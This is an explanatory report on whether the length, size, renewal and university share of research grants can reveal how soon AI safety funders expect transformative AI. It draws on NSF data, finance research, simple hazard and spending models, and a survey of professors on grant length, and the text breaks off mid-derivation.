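# Grant duration, size and renewal as measures of AI safety funders' time horizons

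## What is a funder's time horizon, and why look for it in grant records?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Governments, private foundations and individual donors pay for much of the research done outside the AI companies. They differ over how soon they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Few of them publish a date, but many publish their grants, listing the recipient, the amount and often the period. An outsider might hope to infer from those records when a funder expects transformative AI.

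An AI timeline is a person's or organisation's expectation about when transformative AI will arrive. Strictly, it is a probability distribution. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never arrives. In conversation, people usually give only the median year, and they call a timeline "short" if that year is only a few years away.

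Suppose that at the end of 2026, two funders consider a university's request for five years of funding, starting in January 2027, to train doctoral students and develop ways of inspecting what happens inside neural networks. One funder expects transformative AI in three years, the other in thirty. If the first is right, transformative AI will arrive with two years of the programme left and most of the students not yet graduated, so early results would have to justify the grant. If the second is right, the programme will end 25 years before transformative AI arrives, which is long enough for some of the students to train students of their own. The two funders should value the proposal differently even if they agree about its scientific quality. How much their valuations differ depends on the payoff lag, which is the time between paying for research and the research making a difference, and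 on how widely each funder spreads its probabilities over possible arrival dates.

### Belief, horizon and contract

A funder's AI timeline, time horizon and contract lengths are easily confused. Its AI timeline is its belief about when advanced AI will arrive. Its time horizon is how far ahead it looks when judging whether a grant is worth making, and this shows in its decisions. A funder that rejects every proposal without a use before 2030 has a short horizon, whatever its staff think about AI. Contract length is the number of months in the grant agreement.

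Grantmakers' time horizons can differ from their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* is a post by a grantmaker who works on alternatives to animal protein and puts at least a 50% chance on transformative AI within one to six years. The grantmaker complains that effective-altruist grantmakers outside catastrophic risk do not act as if they had taken this possibility into account. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good.) This is one insider's rough impression of colleagues, some of whom may simply have longer timelines. But if a funder found short timelines plausible and went on funding as before, its grants would not show that belief.

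A funder's horizon can also differ from the length of its contracts. A funder that looks ten years ahead may still sign ten one-year contracts because it wants to check progress every year. Another funder may expect transformative AI in three years but sign a five-year contract, because a good researcher will not leave a permanent job for eighteen months of salary. Inferring the belief behind a contract from its length therefore takes two steps, from contract to horizon and from horizon to belief, and either can fail. Grant records are needed to test whether these inferences are reliable enough to be useful.

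### Who pays and who decides

Public agencies spend money that legislatures appropriate. The main example is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), NSF expected to evaluate over 46,500 proposals and make over 12,900 awards in fiscal year 2024. Staff specialists recommend which proposals to support, and about 50,000 outside scientists and engineers a year advise on programmes and proposals. With so many people involved, it is hard to say whose AI timeline would count as NSF's. Politicians can also change the terms of funding. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees approval power over grants and let agencies end active grants at any time to suit their priorities. NSF planned to follow the proposal but dropped the plan for now,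 according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

Science philanthropies are private foundations that mainly fund scientific research. Their money usually comes from one fortune, and trustees and programme staff decide how to spend it, with advice from scientists. Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research on AI safety among many other subjects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports biomedical scientists from an endowment that goes back to the industrialist Howard Hughes. It is a useful comparison because it works outside AI safety and was funding scientists for years at a time long before anyone asked funders about transformative AI.

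Effective-altruist funders grew out of the effective altruism movement or share its methods. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant there needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in 2026. These figures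 come from *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which introduces its successor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on the advice of evaluators called recommenders. It expected to give $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round, advised by six recommenders, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

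Donors in this last group can have time horizons unrelated to AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace of giving at which a fortune runs out by a planned date instead of lasting for ever. Donors who had chosen to spend down their fortune would want to give faster even if they had never thought about transformative AI.

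### The parts of a grant

An award is the funder's decision to support a project, together with the agreement that sets the conditions. Its grant term is the period from its start date to its planned end date. A multi-year award is one with a grant term longer than twelve months.

NSF makes two types of grant, and the difference matters when measuring grant duration. A standard grant provides a fixed amount for a fixed period, with no promise of more. With a continuing grant, NSF funds an initial period, usually one year, and states that it intends to fund further periods if money is available and the results justify it. According to NSF's *Chapter VI*, the part of its guide that covers awards, these later payments, called continuation payments, have high priority, normally face no competition from new proposals, and are rarely reduced. They are not guaranteed, however. Under the federal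 definition that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reproduces for its grant staff, naming a planned end date does not commit an agency to pay beyond the budget period it has already approved.

After the award, several things can add money or time. The NSF versions are these:

| Event | New money | Effect on dates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation payment | Yes, at the level set out in the award | None | NSF staff, after an annual report |
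| No-cost extension | No | End date moves, by up to 12 months the first time | The recipient the first time, NSF after that |
| Supplement | Yes, usually a small amount | Usually none, at most six extra months | NSF staff, with outside review if it is large |
| Special creativity extension | Yes | Up to two more years | NSF, normally on its own staff's initiative |
| Renewal | Yes, as a new award | A separate period begins | NSF, on a new proposal |

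The distinction between an extension and a renewal applies to US federal grants generally. Under eCFR's *§ 200.309 Modifications to Period of Performance*, the current federal rule, an extension moves the end date of the existing award, while a renewal lets that award expire and starts a new one.

Suppose a laboratory receives a standard NSF grant of $600,000 with a three-year term starting in January 2027. Its annualised size, the total value divided by the term in years, is $200,000. Late in 2029 the laboratory has money left and extends the grant by a year, as the rules allow. A database that records only the latest end date now shows a four-year grant of $150,000 a year, although NSF has made no new funding decision. In January 2031 the laboratory wins a renewal for three more years. Its support spell, the unbroken period of funding from NSF, is then seven years, although NSF never committed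 to more than three years at a time.

Private funders write their own agreements and need not use this vocabulary, but the same events happen to their grants. A comparison across funders therefore has to put those events in the same categories.

### Why outsiders want a proxy

Funders often don't publish their AI timelines. A public agency that named a year would be issuing something close to an official forecast, and a foundation that funds all of science has little reason to form a shared view on AI.

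When funders do discuss timelines, they usually also want something from their audience. Coefficient Giving, for example, has written that timelines are shortening, but in posts that also aimed to attract founders or, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, to recruit staff. This doesn't show that the funder is insincere, but urgency helps to recruit people and raise money, so a reader can't tell from the words alone how much of it the funder would admit to in private. Contracts are worth examining because a three-year contract commits the funder's money.

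It is also unclear whose belief an organisation's statement would report. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were part-timers who spent most of their working lives on research, policy or running organisations. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the announcement that they were stepping back, is in one manager's voice and warns that the others may disagree with parts of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund builds disagreement into its procedure, the S-Process. Each evaluator ranks the projects by priority. The funders then choose which evaluators to defer to and in what proportion, and if several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost according to how much each is giving away. The resulting grants combine several people's judgements. Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and three of them chose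 to stay anonymous, so an outsider could not poll them all.

For these reasons it is tempting to use a proxy, something observable that stands in for something that is not.

### The precedent in finance

Economists have long had a similar problem with shareholders. They want to know whether a company's owners think in months or in decades, and few owners will tell them. Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2005), in *Shareholder investment horizons and the market for corporate control*, inferred the answer from trading. Large US investment institutions have to report their shareholdings every quarter, and the three economists used the reports to calculate how much of its portfolio each institution replaced. Their formula for this "churn rate" simplifies to

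$$CR_{i,t}=\frac{\sum_j |N_{j,t}-N_{j,t-1}|\,P_{j,t}}{\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(N_{j,t}P_{j,t}+N_{j,t-1}P_{j,t-1}\right)}$$

where $N_{j,t}$ is the number of shares in company $j$ that investor $i$ holds at the end of quarter $t$, and $P_{j,t}$ is the share price. The top line is the value of everything bought and sold, the bottom line the average value of the portfolio. An investor who trades nothing scores 0 and one who replaces the whole portfolio scores 2. For each company they then averaged the churn rates of its institutional owners over four quarters, giving more weight to the larger owners. The median came to about 0.39. Since that counts both purchases and sales, just under 20% of the typical portfolio turned over in a quarter, or roughly 80% in a year, which implies a holding period of 12/0.8 = 15 months.

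This number could reflect something other than owners' time horizons, so Gaspar and colleagues tested it. Owners who will soon sell their shares have little reason to monitor managers or hold out for a better price, so a company with such owners should sell for less in a takeover. They found this pattern across 3,814 takeover bids between 1980 and 1999. The premium that the buyer paid was 3% lower when the owners' typical holding period was 11 months instead of 15. The result held after they controlled for the owners' appetite for risk, their share of the company and the volume of trading in its stock. The paper became a standard reference, with 409 citations listed in EconPapers, an index of economics research.

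The parallel with grants is helpful but limited. Churn rates estimate an investor's horizon, and nobody in this literature claims to recover a belief about the date of some future event. Gaspar and colleagues list other reasons for short holding periods, such as customers who move their money in and out of a fund so often that its managers cannot wait. *Long-Term Investing* (Warren, 2014), a review of research on what determines investors' horizons, likewise traces them to many connected influences, including the investor's circumstances and the design of the institutions around it. The finance research therefore supports inferring horizons from behaviour, but gives reason for caution about inferring beliefs from those horizons.

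Shareholdings and grants also differ in how their length is set. A shareholder can sell on any working day, so a holding lasts until the shareholder decides to end it, whereas a funder writes the end date into the agreement before the work starts. The newer measure in *Holding Horizon* times each holding from the first purchase until the fund no longer has any of the shares. Its closest equivalent in philanthropy is the support spell, which includes all renewals, and the term of a single grant is much less comparable.

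Finance researchers use imperfect measures of time horizons partly because they have few others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *New Data Shed Light on Mutual Fund Time Horizons* (2018) argues that the turnover figure for mutual funds deserves attention because, though flawed, it is the only widely available indicator of their horizons. People turn to grant databases for much the same reason. Four measures from these databases might indicate a funder's horizon. The first two are the grant's term and its size, both in total and per year. The third is the renewal rate, the proportion of grants that lead to a new grant for the same recipient after a new decision by the funder. The fourth is the academic share, the part of a funder's money that goes into multi-year awards at universities, where a single doctorate can easily take five years.

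## How should beliefs about AI timelines change the grants a funder makes?

A grant measure can reveal a funder's beliefs about AI timelines only if those beliefs noticeably affect it. A small model shows how much they should affect contract length.

### Contract length

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided that it has not arrived already. Statisticians call the rate of arrival the hazard, and in this case the hazard is constant. For a funder whose median wait is $m$ years, it is

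$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{m}$$

and the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, which equals $2^{-t/m}$. That chance is one half after $m$ years and one quarter after $2m$ years. A median of three years gives a hazard of 0.23, or about a 21% chance of arrival in each year. A median of twenty years gives 0.035, or about 3.4% a year.

Now let the funder sign a grant with a term of $T$ years, and count each month of work as useful if it comes before transformative AI arrives. Averaging the chance of that over the whole term gives the share of the grant that the funder should expect to pass before arrival:

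$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-ht}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-hT}}{hT}$$

If a funder's median timeline is three years, it expects about 26 of the 36 months in a three-year grant to be useful, a share of about 0.72. With a median of twenty years, it expects about 34 useful months, a share of about 0.95.

If the funder made three one-year grants in a row instead of one three-year grant, and stopped once transformative AI arrived, it would expect to pay for about three useless months rather than ten. The seven months of funding it saves are valuable only if money still has a good use after arrival. The recipient would also have to apply two more times, and the funder might lose a researcher who wants a secure job. A three-year contract therefore has fairly small disadvantages for this funder, and two funders whose median timelines are 17 years apart might well sign the same one.

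### Payoff lag

In the model so far, every month of work is useful immediately. That suits a team that tests new AI systems as companies release them, but most research has to be finished, published and used by others before it makes a difference. Suppose the results of a three-year grant start to matter only two years after it ends. The lag is then five years from the start of the grant, and the chance that the results come in time is $2^{-5/m}$. This is about 0.31 for the funder with a three-year median and 0.84 for the funder with a twenty-year median.

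| | Median 3 years | Median 20 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a 1-year grant before arrival | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| Share of a 3-year grant before arrival | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Share of a 5-year grant before arrival | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| Chance that results due in 3 years come in time | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Chance that results due in 5 years come in time | 0.31 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Chance that results due in 7 years come in time | 0.20 | 0.78 | 4.0 |

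How long a project takes to have an effect separates the two beliefs much better than the length of its grant does. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from the first plan to real influence. A one-year grant to start such a book therefore funds slow work, while a five-year grant to a team that tests AI systems funds quick work. By the table, the funder with a three-year median should give the book a 31% chance of arriving in time and expect 59% of the testing to be useful. If the two projects were otherwise equally good, this funder should choose the longer grant.

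Projects are rarely equally good, though. Suppose a funder must choose between a project that pays off after one year and another that pays off after five. A funder with a three-year median should choose the slower project only if its expected benefit is at least 2.5 times as large, because $2^{4/3}\approx 2.5$. For a funder with a twenty-year median, 1.15 times is enough. If the slower project offers twice the benefit, the two funders make different choices, and an outsider can learn something about their timelines. If it offers three times the benefit, both funders choose it.

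Slow work may often be promising enough to fund even if the funder has short timelines. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so he reckons that a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He says people's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. A grant for exceptionally promising slow work is therefore weak evidence that the funder has a long timeline.

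### If the hazard is not constant

Many people who expect transformative AI soon think the chance of its arriving in a given year is low now and rising. Suppose this hazard starts at zero and rises linearly, with the same medians $m$ as before. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived after $t$ years is then $2^{-(t/m)^2}$. On average, the share of a three-year grant that passes before arrival is 0.81 under the short timeline and 0.99 under the long one. Results due in five years have a 0.15 chance of coming in time under the short timeline and a 0.96 chance under the long one. A rising hazard therefore makes contract length slightly less informative than before and payoff lag considerably more informative.

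Published forecasts usually also have a long tail of late dates. Ord reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, about four years away, but he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. With a constant hazard and the same median, the chance that it takes longer would fall to 10% after only 13 years. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, compared with about 2 to 40 years for a constant hazard with the same median.

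Two funders with the same median forecast for when transformative AI will arrive can value slow work differently. One may be nearly sure it will arrive within a decade, while the other thinks there is a large chance it won't. Funding work that takes ten years to have an effect makes far more sense for the second funder. At best, the decision to fund such work shows how likely a funder thinks it is that transformative AI will take longer than ten years. An outsider can't infer the funder's median from that without knowing the shape of the whole distribution.

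### If work still matters afterwards

The model also gives results no value if they come after transformative AI. If late results instead keep half their value, work with a five-year lag is worth 0.66 of its full value to the funder with the short timeline and 0.92 to the funder with the longer one, and the ratio drops from 2.7 to 1.4. Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that mature later, but disrupted work may still be worth something.

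Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about unfinished research, discusses the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI would be rapidly speeding up its own development. On this view, investments might grow by 10 to 100 times before the money is spent, and AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring people. A funder that accepted this argument could expect transformative AI very soon and still spend little now, so its grant records would look like those of a funder that expected transformative AI in fifty years.

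### How fast to spend

Patient philanthropy, an older case for waiting that is unrelated to AI, holds that donors can often do more good by investing their money and giving it away much later. The economist Philip Trammell made this argument in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in two centuries. Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that poor people could invest the money themselves if donors gave it to them today.

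The possibility that transformative AI will make money useless weakens the case for waiting to spend it. In the standard economic model of saving, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, a donor weighs investment growth against a discount rate, the rate at which future spending loses value. If each doubling of spending brings the same extra benefit, the donor should spend a share of capital each year equal to the discount rate. If the discount rate is the yearly chance that such AI arrives, that share is 23% for a donor whose median estimate is three years away and 3.5% for one whose median is twenty. The rule is crude because it assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that there is only one donor, but it shows why total spending should respond strongly to timelines.

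Two more detailed models give the same direction but different amounts. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats all donors to AI safety as a single fund that decides once a decade how much to spend. It assumes that everyone dies if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives before donors have paid for enough safety research. The time until AGI arrives and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and each follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for values many times larger than the median. If humanity survives, the donors benefit from whatever money they have left.

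In this model, if the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is for annual spending to peak at about 3% of capital. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not appeared. If the median is a century away, it is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend much faster spending. With most of its features switched off, their model comes down to

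$$\dot M=rM-x,\qquad \dot R=x^{\eta},\qquad U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$$

Here $M$ is the fund's money, which earns a return $r$ and shrinks with spending $x$. Spending adds to a stock of safety research $R$, with diminishing returns. At the chosen value of $\eta=0.3$, doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. The AI timeline is $p(t)$. The fraction is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time $t$. It rises along an S-shaped curve as research accumulates, reaching one half when $R=R_0$, and $l$ sets the curve's steepness. The fund chooses its spending to maximize $U$, the overall chance of success. The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

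With a median timeline of 2030, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was 25% to 35% of capital a year, depending on how hard the safety problem is. With a median of 2050, it was roughly 5% to 15%. For the hardest problem, the best rate was at the top of the range on the short timeline and at the bottom on the long one, because a fund with decades left does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective-altruist community was spending at most 3% a year.

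Their numbers should be treated with caution. The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. His estimate of the community's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In a later run that varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year.

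The gap between 5% and 35% is partly due to what each model assumes about money after AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the fund gets no benefit from leftover money, so it has little reason to keep any. In the other model, leftover money has value, and its author mentions that spending was much faster in an earlier version without this feature, in some conditions using up the whole budget. To infer a funder's timeline from its spending rate, an outsider would therefore need to know what the funder thinks money will be worth after AGI.

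These models calculate how much money a fund should pay out each year, but none of them includes individual grants. A funder could pay out 30% of its capital through hundreds of one-year grants or a few large three-year ones.

### Planning for an unlikely date

Even a funder with a clear timeline need not plan for the date it thinks most likely. Its money may do more good on another one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In his first model, the value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is the product of three ratios:

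$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The $p$ terms are the probabilities of soon and later arrival. The $n$ terms measure how well today's researchers can tell what will be useful, and the $r$ terms measure how much work other people will do on each problem before the deadline. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though odds of 0.22 to 1 mean early AI has a probability of only 18%. This is because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem if AI comes early.

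Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. In that model, work aimed at later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and individual researchers' estimates varied enough to reverse the result.

Forethought's more recent *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives funders a reason to lean towards later dates. It finds that extra effort would do most to prevent AI from taking over on timelines of two to ten years, with people who can start work immediately doing most good at the short end and money doing most good at the long end. Money takes longer to have an effect because organisations have to be founded and researchers trained. A funder who believes that transformative AI will probably arrive in three years could therefore still choose grants that suit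 its arrival in nine.

Cook and Corlouer's model supports this kind of bet on a later date only occasionally, for instance when success is very unlikely soon but a few more decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds. Since there are arguments in both directions, a portfolio full of quick projects, or of slow ones, does not reliably show whether the funder's timeline is short or long.

### What each measure should show

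Shorter timelines could lead a funder to make either longer or shorter grants. A funder that expects rapid change may prefer shorter grants so that it can redirect its money. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. He thought that specific research done decades early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. A funder that expects to know much more in a year about which work will help has reason not to commit its money for three years.

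On the other hand, a recipient who spends two months on an application loses a larger share of the remaining time if only three years are left. Long contracts also save grantmakers time, and Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth. In the post where it describes its shortening timelines, it also reports recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These are only two examples, but they show that a funder can feel great urgency without moving to one-year terms.

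Theory gives a firmer prediction about **grant size**. If shorter timelines make a funder spend faster and its staff can handle only a limited number of grants, the average grant has to grow. The prediction is clearer for the amount per year than for the total, because cutting a grant from three years to one reduces the total by two thirds even if the recipient gets the same amount each year. It is also clearer for changes within one funder than for comparisons between funders, since a rich funder can make large grants whatever it believes about timelines.

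Larger grants can also have other causes. Coefficient Giving says it is also spending faster because it expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It argues that groups need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. *we need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late. A funder could accept the point about hiring and planning without having a particularly short timeline.

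It is unclear how short AI timelines would affect a funder's renewal rate. A funder that expects advanced AI soon may prefer teams it already knows, since a new one takes time to build. But if it revises its plans every year, it will also drop more projects. Shorter grants come up for renewal more often, though an early arrival of advanced AI would leave time for fewer renewals. The renewal rate also depends on each grant's original length.

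Funders with shorter timelines should give a smaller share of their money to multi-year university awards, because much of the benefit of these awards comes from training people. A funder whose median estimate for transformative AI is three years away would give a student starting a five-year doctorate only a 0.31 chance of graduating before it arrives. In 2014, when expert surveys put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, Ord argued that training and field-building were best done early, and direct research mostly later. If only a few years are left, the same reasoning favours direct research. Forethought considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this takes until 2035 or 2045.

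Recipient type is the closest measure of payoff lag, the time before the work should start to matter, but it is a rough one. A professor's group may publish a useful method within months, and doctoral students do research long before they graduate. An independent organisation may spend ten years building a field. Sorting grants by when the work should start to matter would be better, though someone would have to read the grant descriptions.

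Averaging all of a funder's grants can also hide a division of labour between its teams. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines, so an average of all their grants would describe neither approach.

### How good is a proxy?

The ratios in the table compare how two funders should value a grant. They do not give the chance that either funder will make it. An outsider trying to infer beliefs needs to know how often funders with each belief behave in the way observed. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

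$$LR=\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{short timeline})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{long timeline})}$$

To update, the outsider multiplies their prior odds of a short timeline by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is useless as a proxy. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more informative the observation is.

As an invented example, suppose 100 funders each have a median AI timeline of three years and another 100 each have a median of twenty. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second mostly sign contracts of a year or less, the likelihood ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. An outsider who picks one of the 200 at random and finds that it mostly signs short contracts should raise the probability that it has a short timeline from 50% to 60%.

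Suppose also that 70 of the funders with short timelines, but only 10 of the others, give less than a tenth of their money to work with a payoff lag of over five years. Observing this in a funder has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the probability that the funder has short timelines from 50% to 88%. If the funder instead gives a tenth or more to such work, the ratio is 30/90, or one third, and the probability falls from 50% to 25%.

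The outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios for short contracts and quick work, which gives 10.5, only if the two habits are unrelated among funders with the same timeline. If the funders that avoid slow work are mostly the ones that sign short contracts, the contracts add little information. The ratios also depend on which funders are in the comparison. If another 20 of the funders with long timelines had to sign one-year contracts because their own donors give one year at a time, the likelihood ratio for short contracts would fall from 1.5 to 1.

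## How long do public agencies and science philanthropies fund research for?

NSF research grants last about three years on average, which gives outsiders a baseline for judging whether an AI safety grant is short. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists an average duration of 3.0 years in the agency's plan for fiscal year 2025 and 3.2 years in its request for 2027. An earlier NSF budget request lists 3.1 years for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

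| Fiscal year | 2022 actual | 2023 estimate | 2024 request | 2025 plan | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (years) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Research grants awarded | 8,700 | 9,400 | 10,800 | 5,800 | 2,100 |
| Share of proposals funded | 27% | 25% | 26% | 18% | 7% |

Only the 2022 column describes awards that NSF had already made. The other columns are estimates and plans, which Congress can overrule. For fiscal year 2026, NSF requested $3.9 billion and Congress gave it $8.75 billion, so the proposed cut to 2,100 awards may not happen.

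NSF seems to treat three years as the normal length of a research project and to plan for less money by funding fewer projects. The number of research grants falls by a third between 2022 and the 2025 plan, and the 2027 request would cut nearly two thirds of the remainder. The lowest and highest average grant lengths differ by only about ten weeks.

This stability is a reason to doubt that contract length is good evidence of an agency's beliefs. An agency that keeps its average contract at three years while planning for a budget less than half its current size would probably also keep it there if its staff changed their minds about AI.

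The average is also too broad to reveal a change confined to AI research, which accounts for about 11% of NSF's 2025 plan ($965 million of $8.8 billion). If AI projects also made up 11% of its research grants, and NSF cut their terms from three years to two because it had come to expect transformative AI soon, the agency-wide average would fall by only 0.11 years, hardly more than the rounding in the published figures. Anyone looking for such a change would have to examine NSF's AI programmes separately.

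### Three years at most American funders

Other American funders also favour three years. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) examined 222,041 grants from Dimensions, a database of published awards from 233 US funders. The grants were made between 2000 and 2012 to researchers at the 150 or so American institutions with the largest research budgets, and each ran for up to ten years and was worth up to $2 million. The median grant in this sample lasted three years and was worth $300,000.

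Grants of more than six years were extremely rare. Myers and Tham wondered whether some funders offer a small amount of money over a long period, as a kind of insurance for the researcher, but fewer than 1.5% of the grants were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. Longer grants were larger per year as well as in total.

Myers and Tham excluded grants above $2 million or longer than ten years, which probably removed some of the longest commitments, such as those to large research centres. They also stopped at 2012 because the database measures grant length retrospectively, so recent long grants would have been missing or incomplete. These lengths may also include extensions.

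Three-year grants were already the norm in 2000–2012, when few public funders had any reason to think about transformative AI, and NSF's average grant length in 2022 was almost the same. Outsiders should therefore expect an American funder with no view on AI timelines to give three-year grants for AI safety research.

Myers and Tham suggest several reasons why funders rarely award grants longer than six years. Funders may prefer to pay for risky work in stages so they can learn from the first results. Long commitments are also hard to fit into annual budgets, and some funders have rules against them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, limits each segment of a grant to five years. An NIH programme manager who was certain that transformative AI was a century away could not show this by awarding a ten-year grant.

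### How length changes researchers' plans

A funder in a hurry might shorten its grants to make researchers work faster. Myers and Tham surveyed researchers to test whether this would work. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they emailed 131,672 professors at the same 150 or so institutions and received usable answers from 4,175 who did research, in fields from engineering to history.

Each professor had to imagine receiving a grant unexpectedly. The survey set its value at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes that the grant would make to their research. For each option, Myers and Tham estimated

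$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta_A\log A_i+\beta_D\log D_i+\epsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if professor $i$ chose the option and 0 otherwise, $A_i$ is the amount and $D_i$ the duration. Multiplying each coefficient by $\ln 2$ gives the effect of doubling the length or the amount, in percentage points:

| Change in research | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling length | Effect of doubling amount |
|---|---|---|---|
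| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Enlarge current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Be more accurate | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects remain statistically significant after Myers and Tham correct for testing all ten at once: both effects on speed, and the effect of a larger amount on the size of current projects. Longer grants make researchers care slightly less about speed. If a funder offered two years instead of four, about 4 more professors in every 100 would name speed as a priority. This is little reason to shorten a grant, even for a funder that expects transformative AI in three years and wants results before then.

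The average effect of longer grants on risk-taking is close to zero, but the effect differs between professors with tenure (a permanent post) and those without. Tenured professors plan riskier work when grants are longer. Their response is about 10 percentage points stronger per log unit of grant length than that of professors without tenure, or about 3 points stronger for an extension from five years to seven. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure face reviews of their own performance within a few years, however long their grant lasts.

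These answers are about hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the people emailed completed the survey. Myers and Tham compared the salaries that respondents reported with public records and found a correlation of about 0.75, which suggests that most people answered with some care. They also randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which raised the completion rate from 1.9% to 4.5%. They used this variation to correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't, but the correction made little difference.

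A more serious limitation for AI safety is that the shortest hypothetical grant lasted two years. The experiment cannot show how people would behave on a six-month grant, when they might have to start looking for the next one almost immediately. It also covered only professors, who have a university post to fall back on.

### What another year is worth

In the second experiment, the professors had to choose between two grants from an anonymous donor. The first was for a stated amount and lasted two to five years. The second lasted six to ten years, and each professor named the amount that would make it exactly as attractive as the first. Neither grant could be extended, so unspent money would be lost at the end.

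Myers and Tham assume that the value of a grant to a researcher is

$$v=\alpha A^{\gamma}D^{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the researcher cares about money compared with time. Two grants are then equally attractive if

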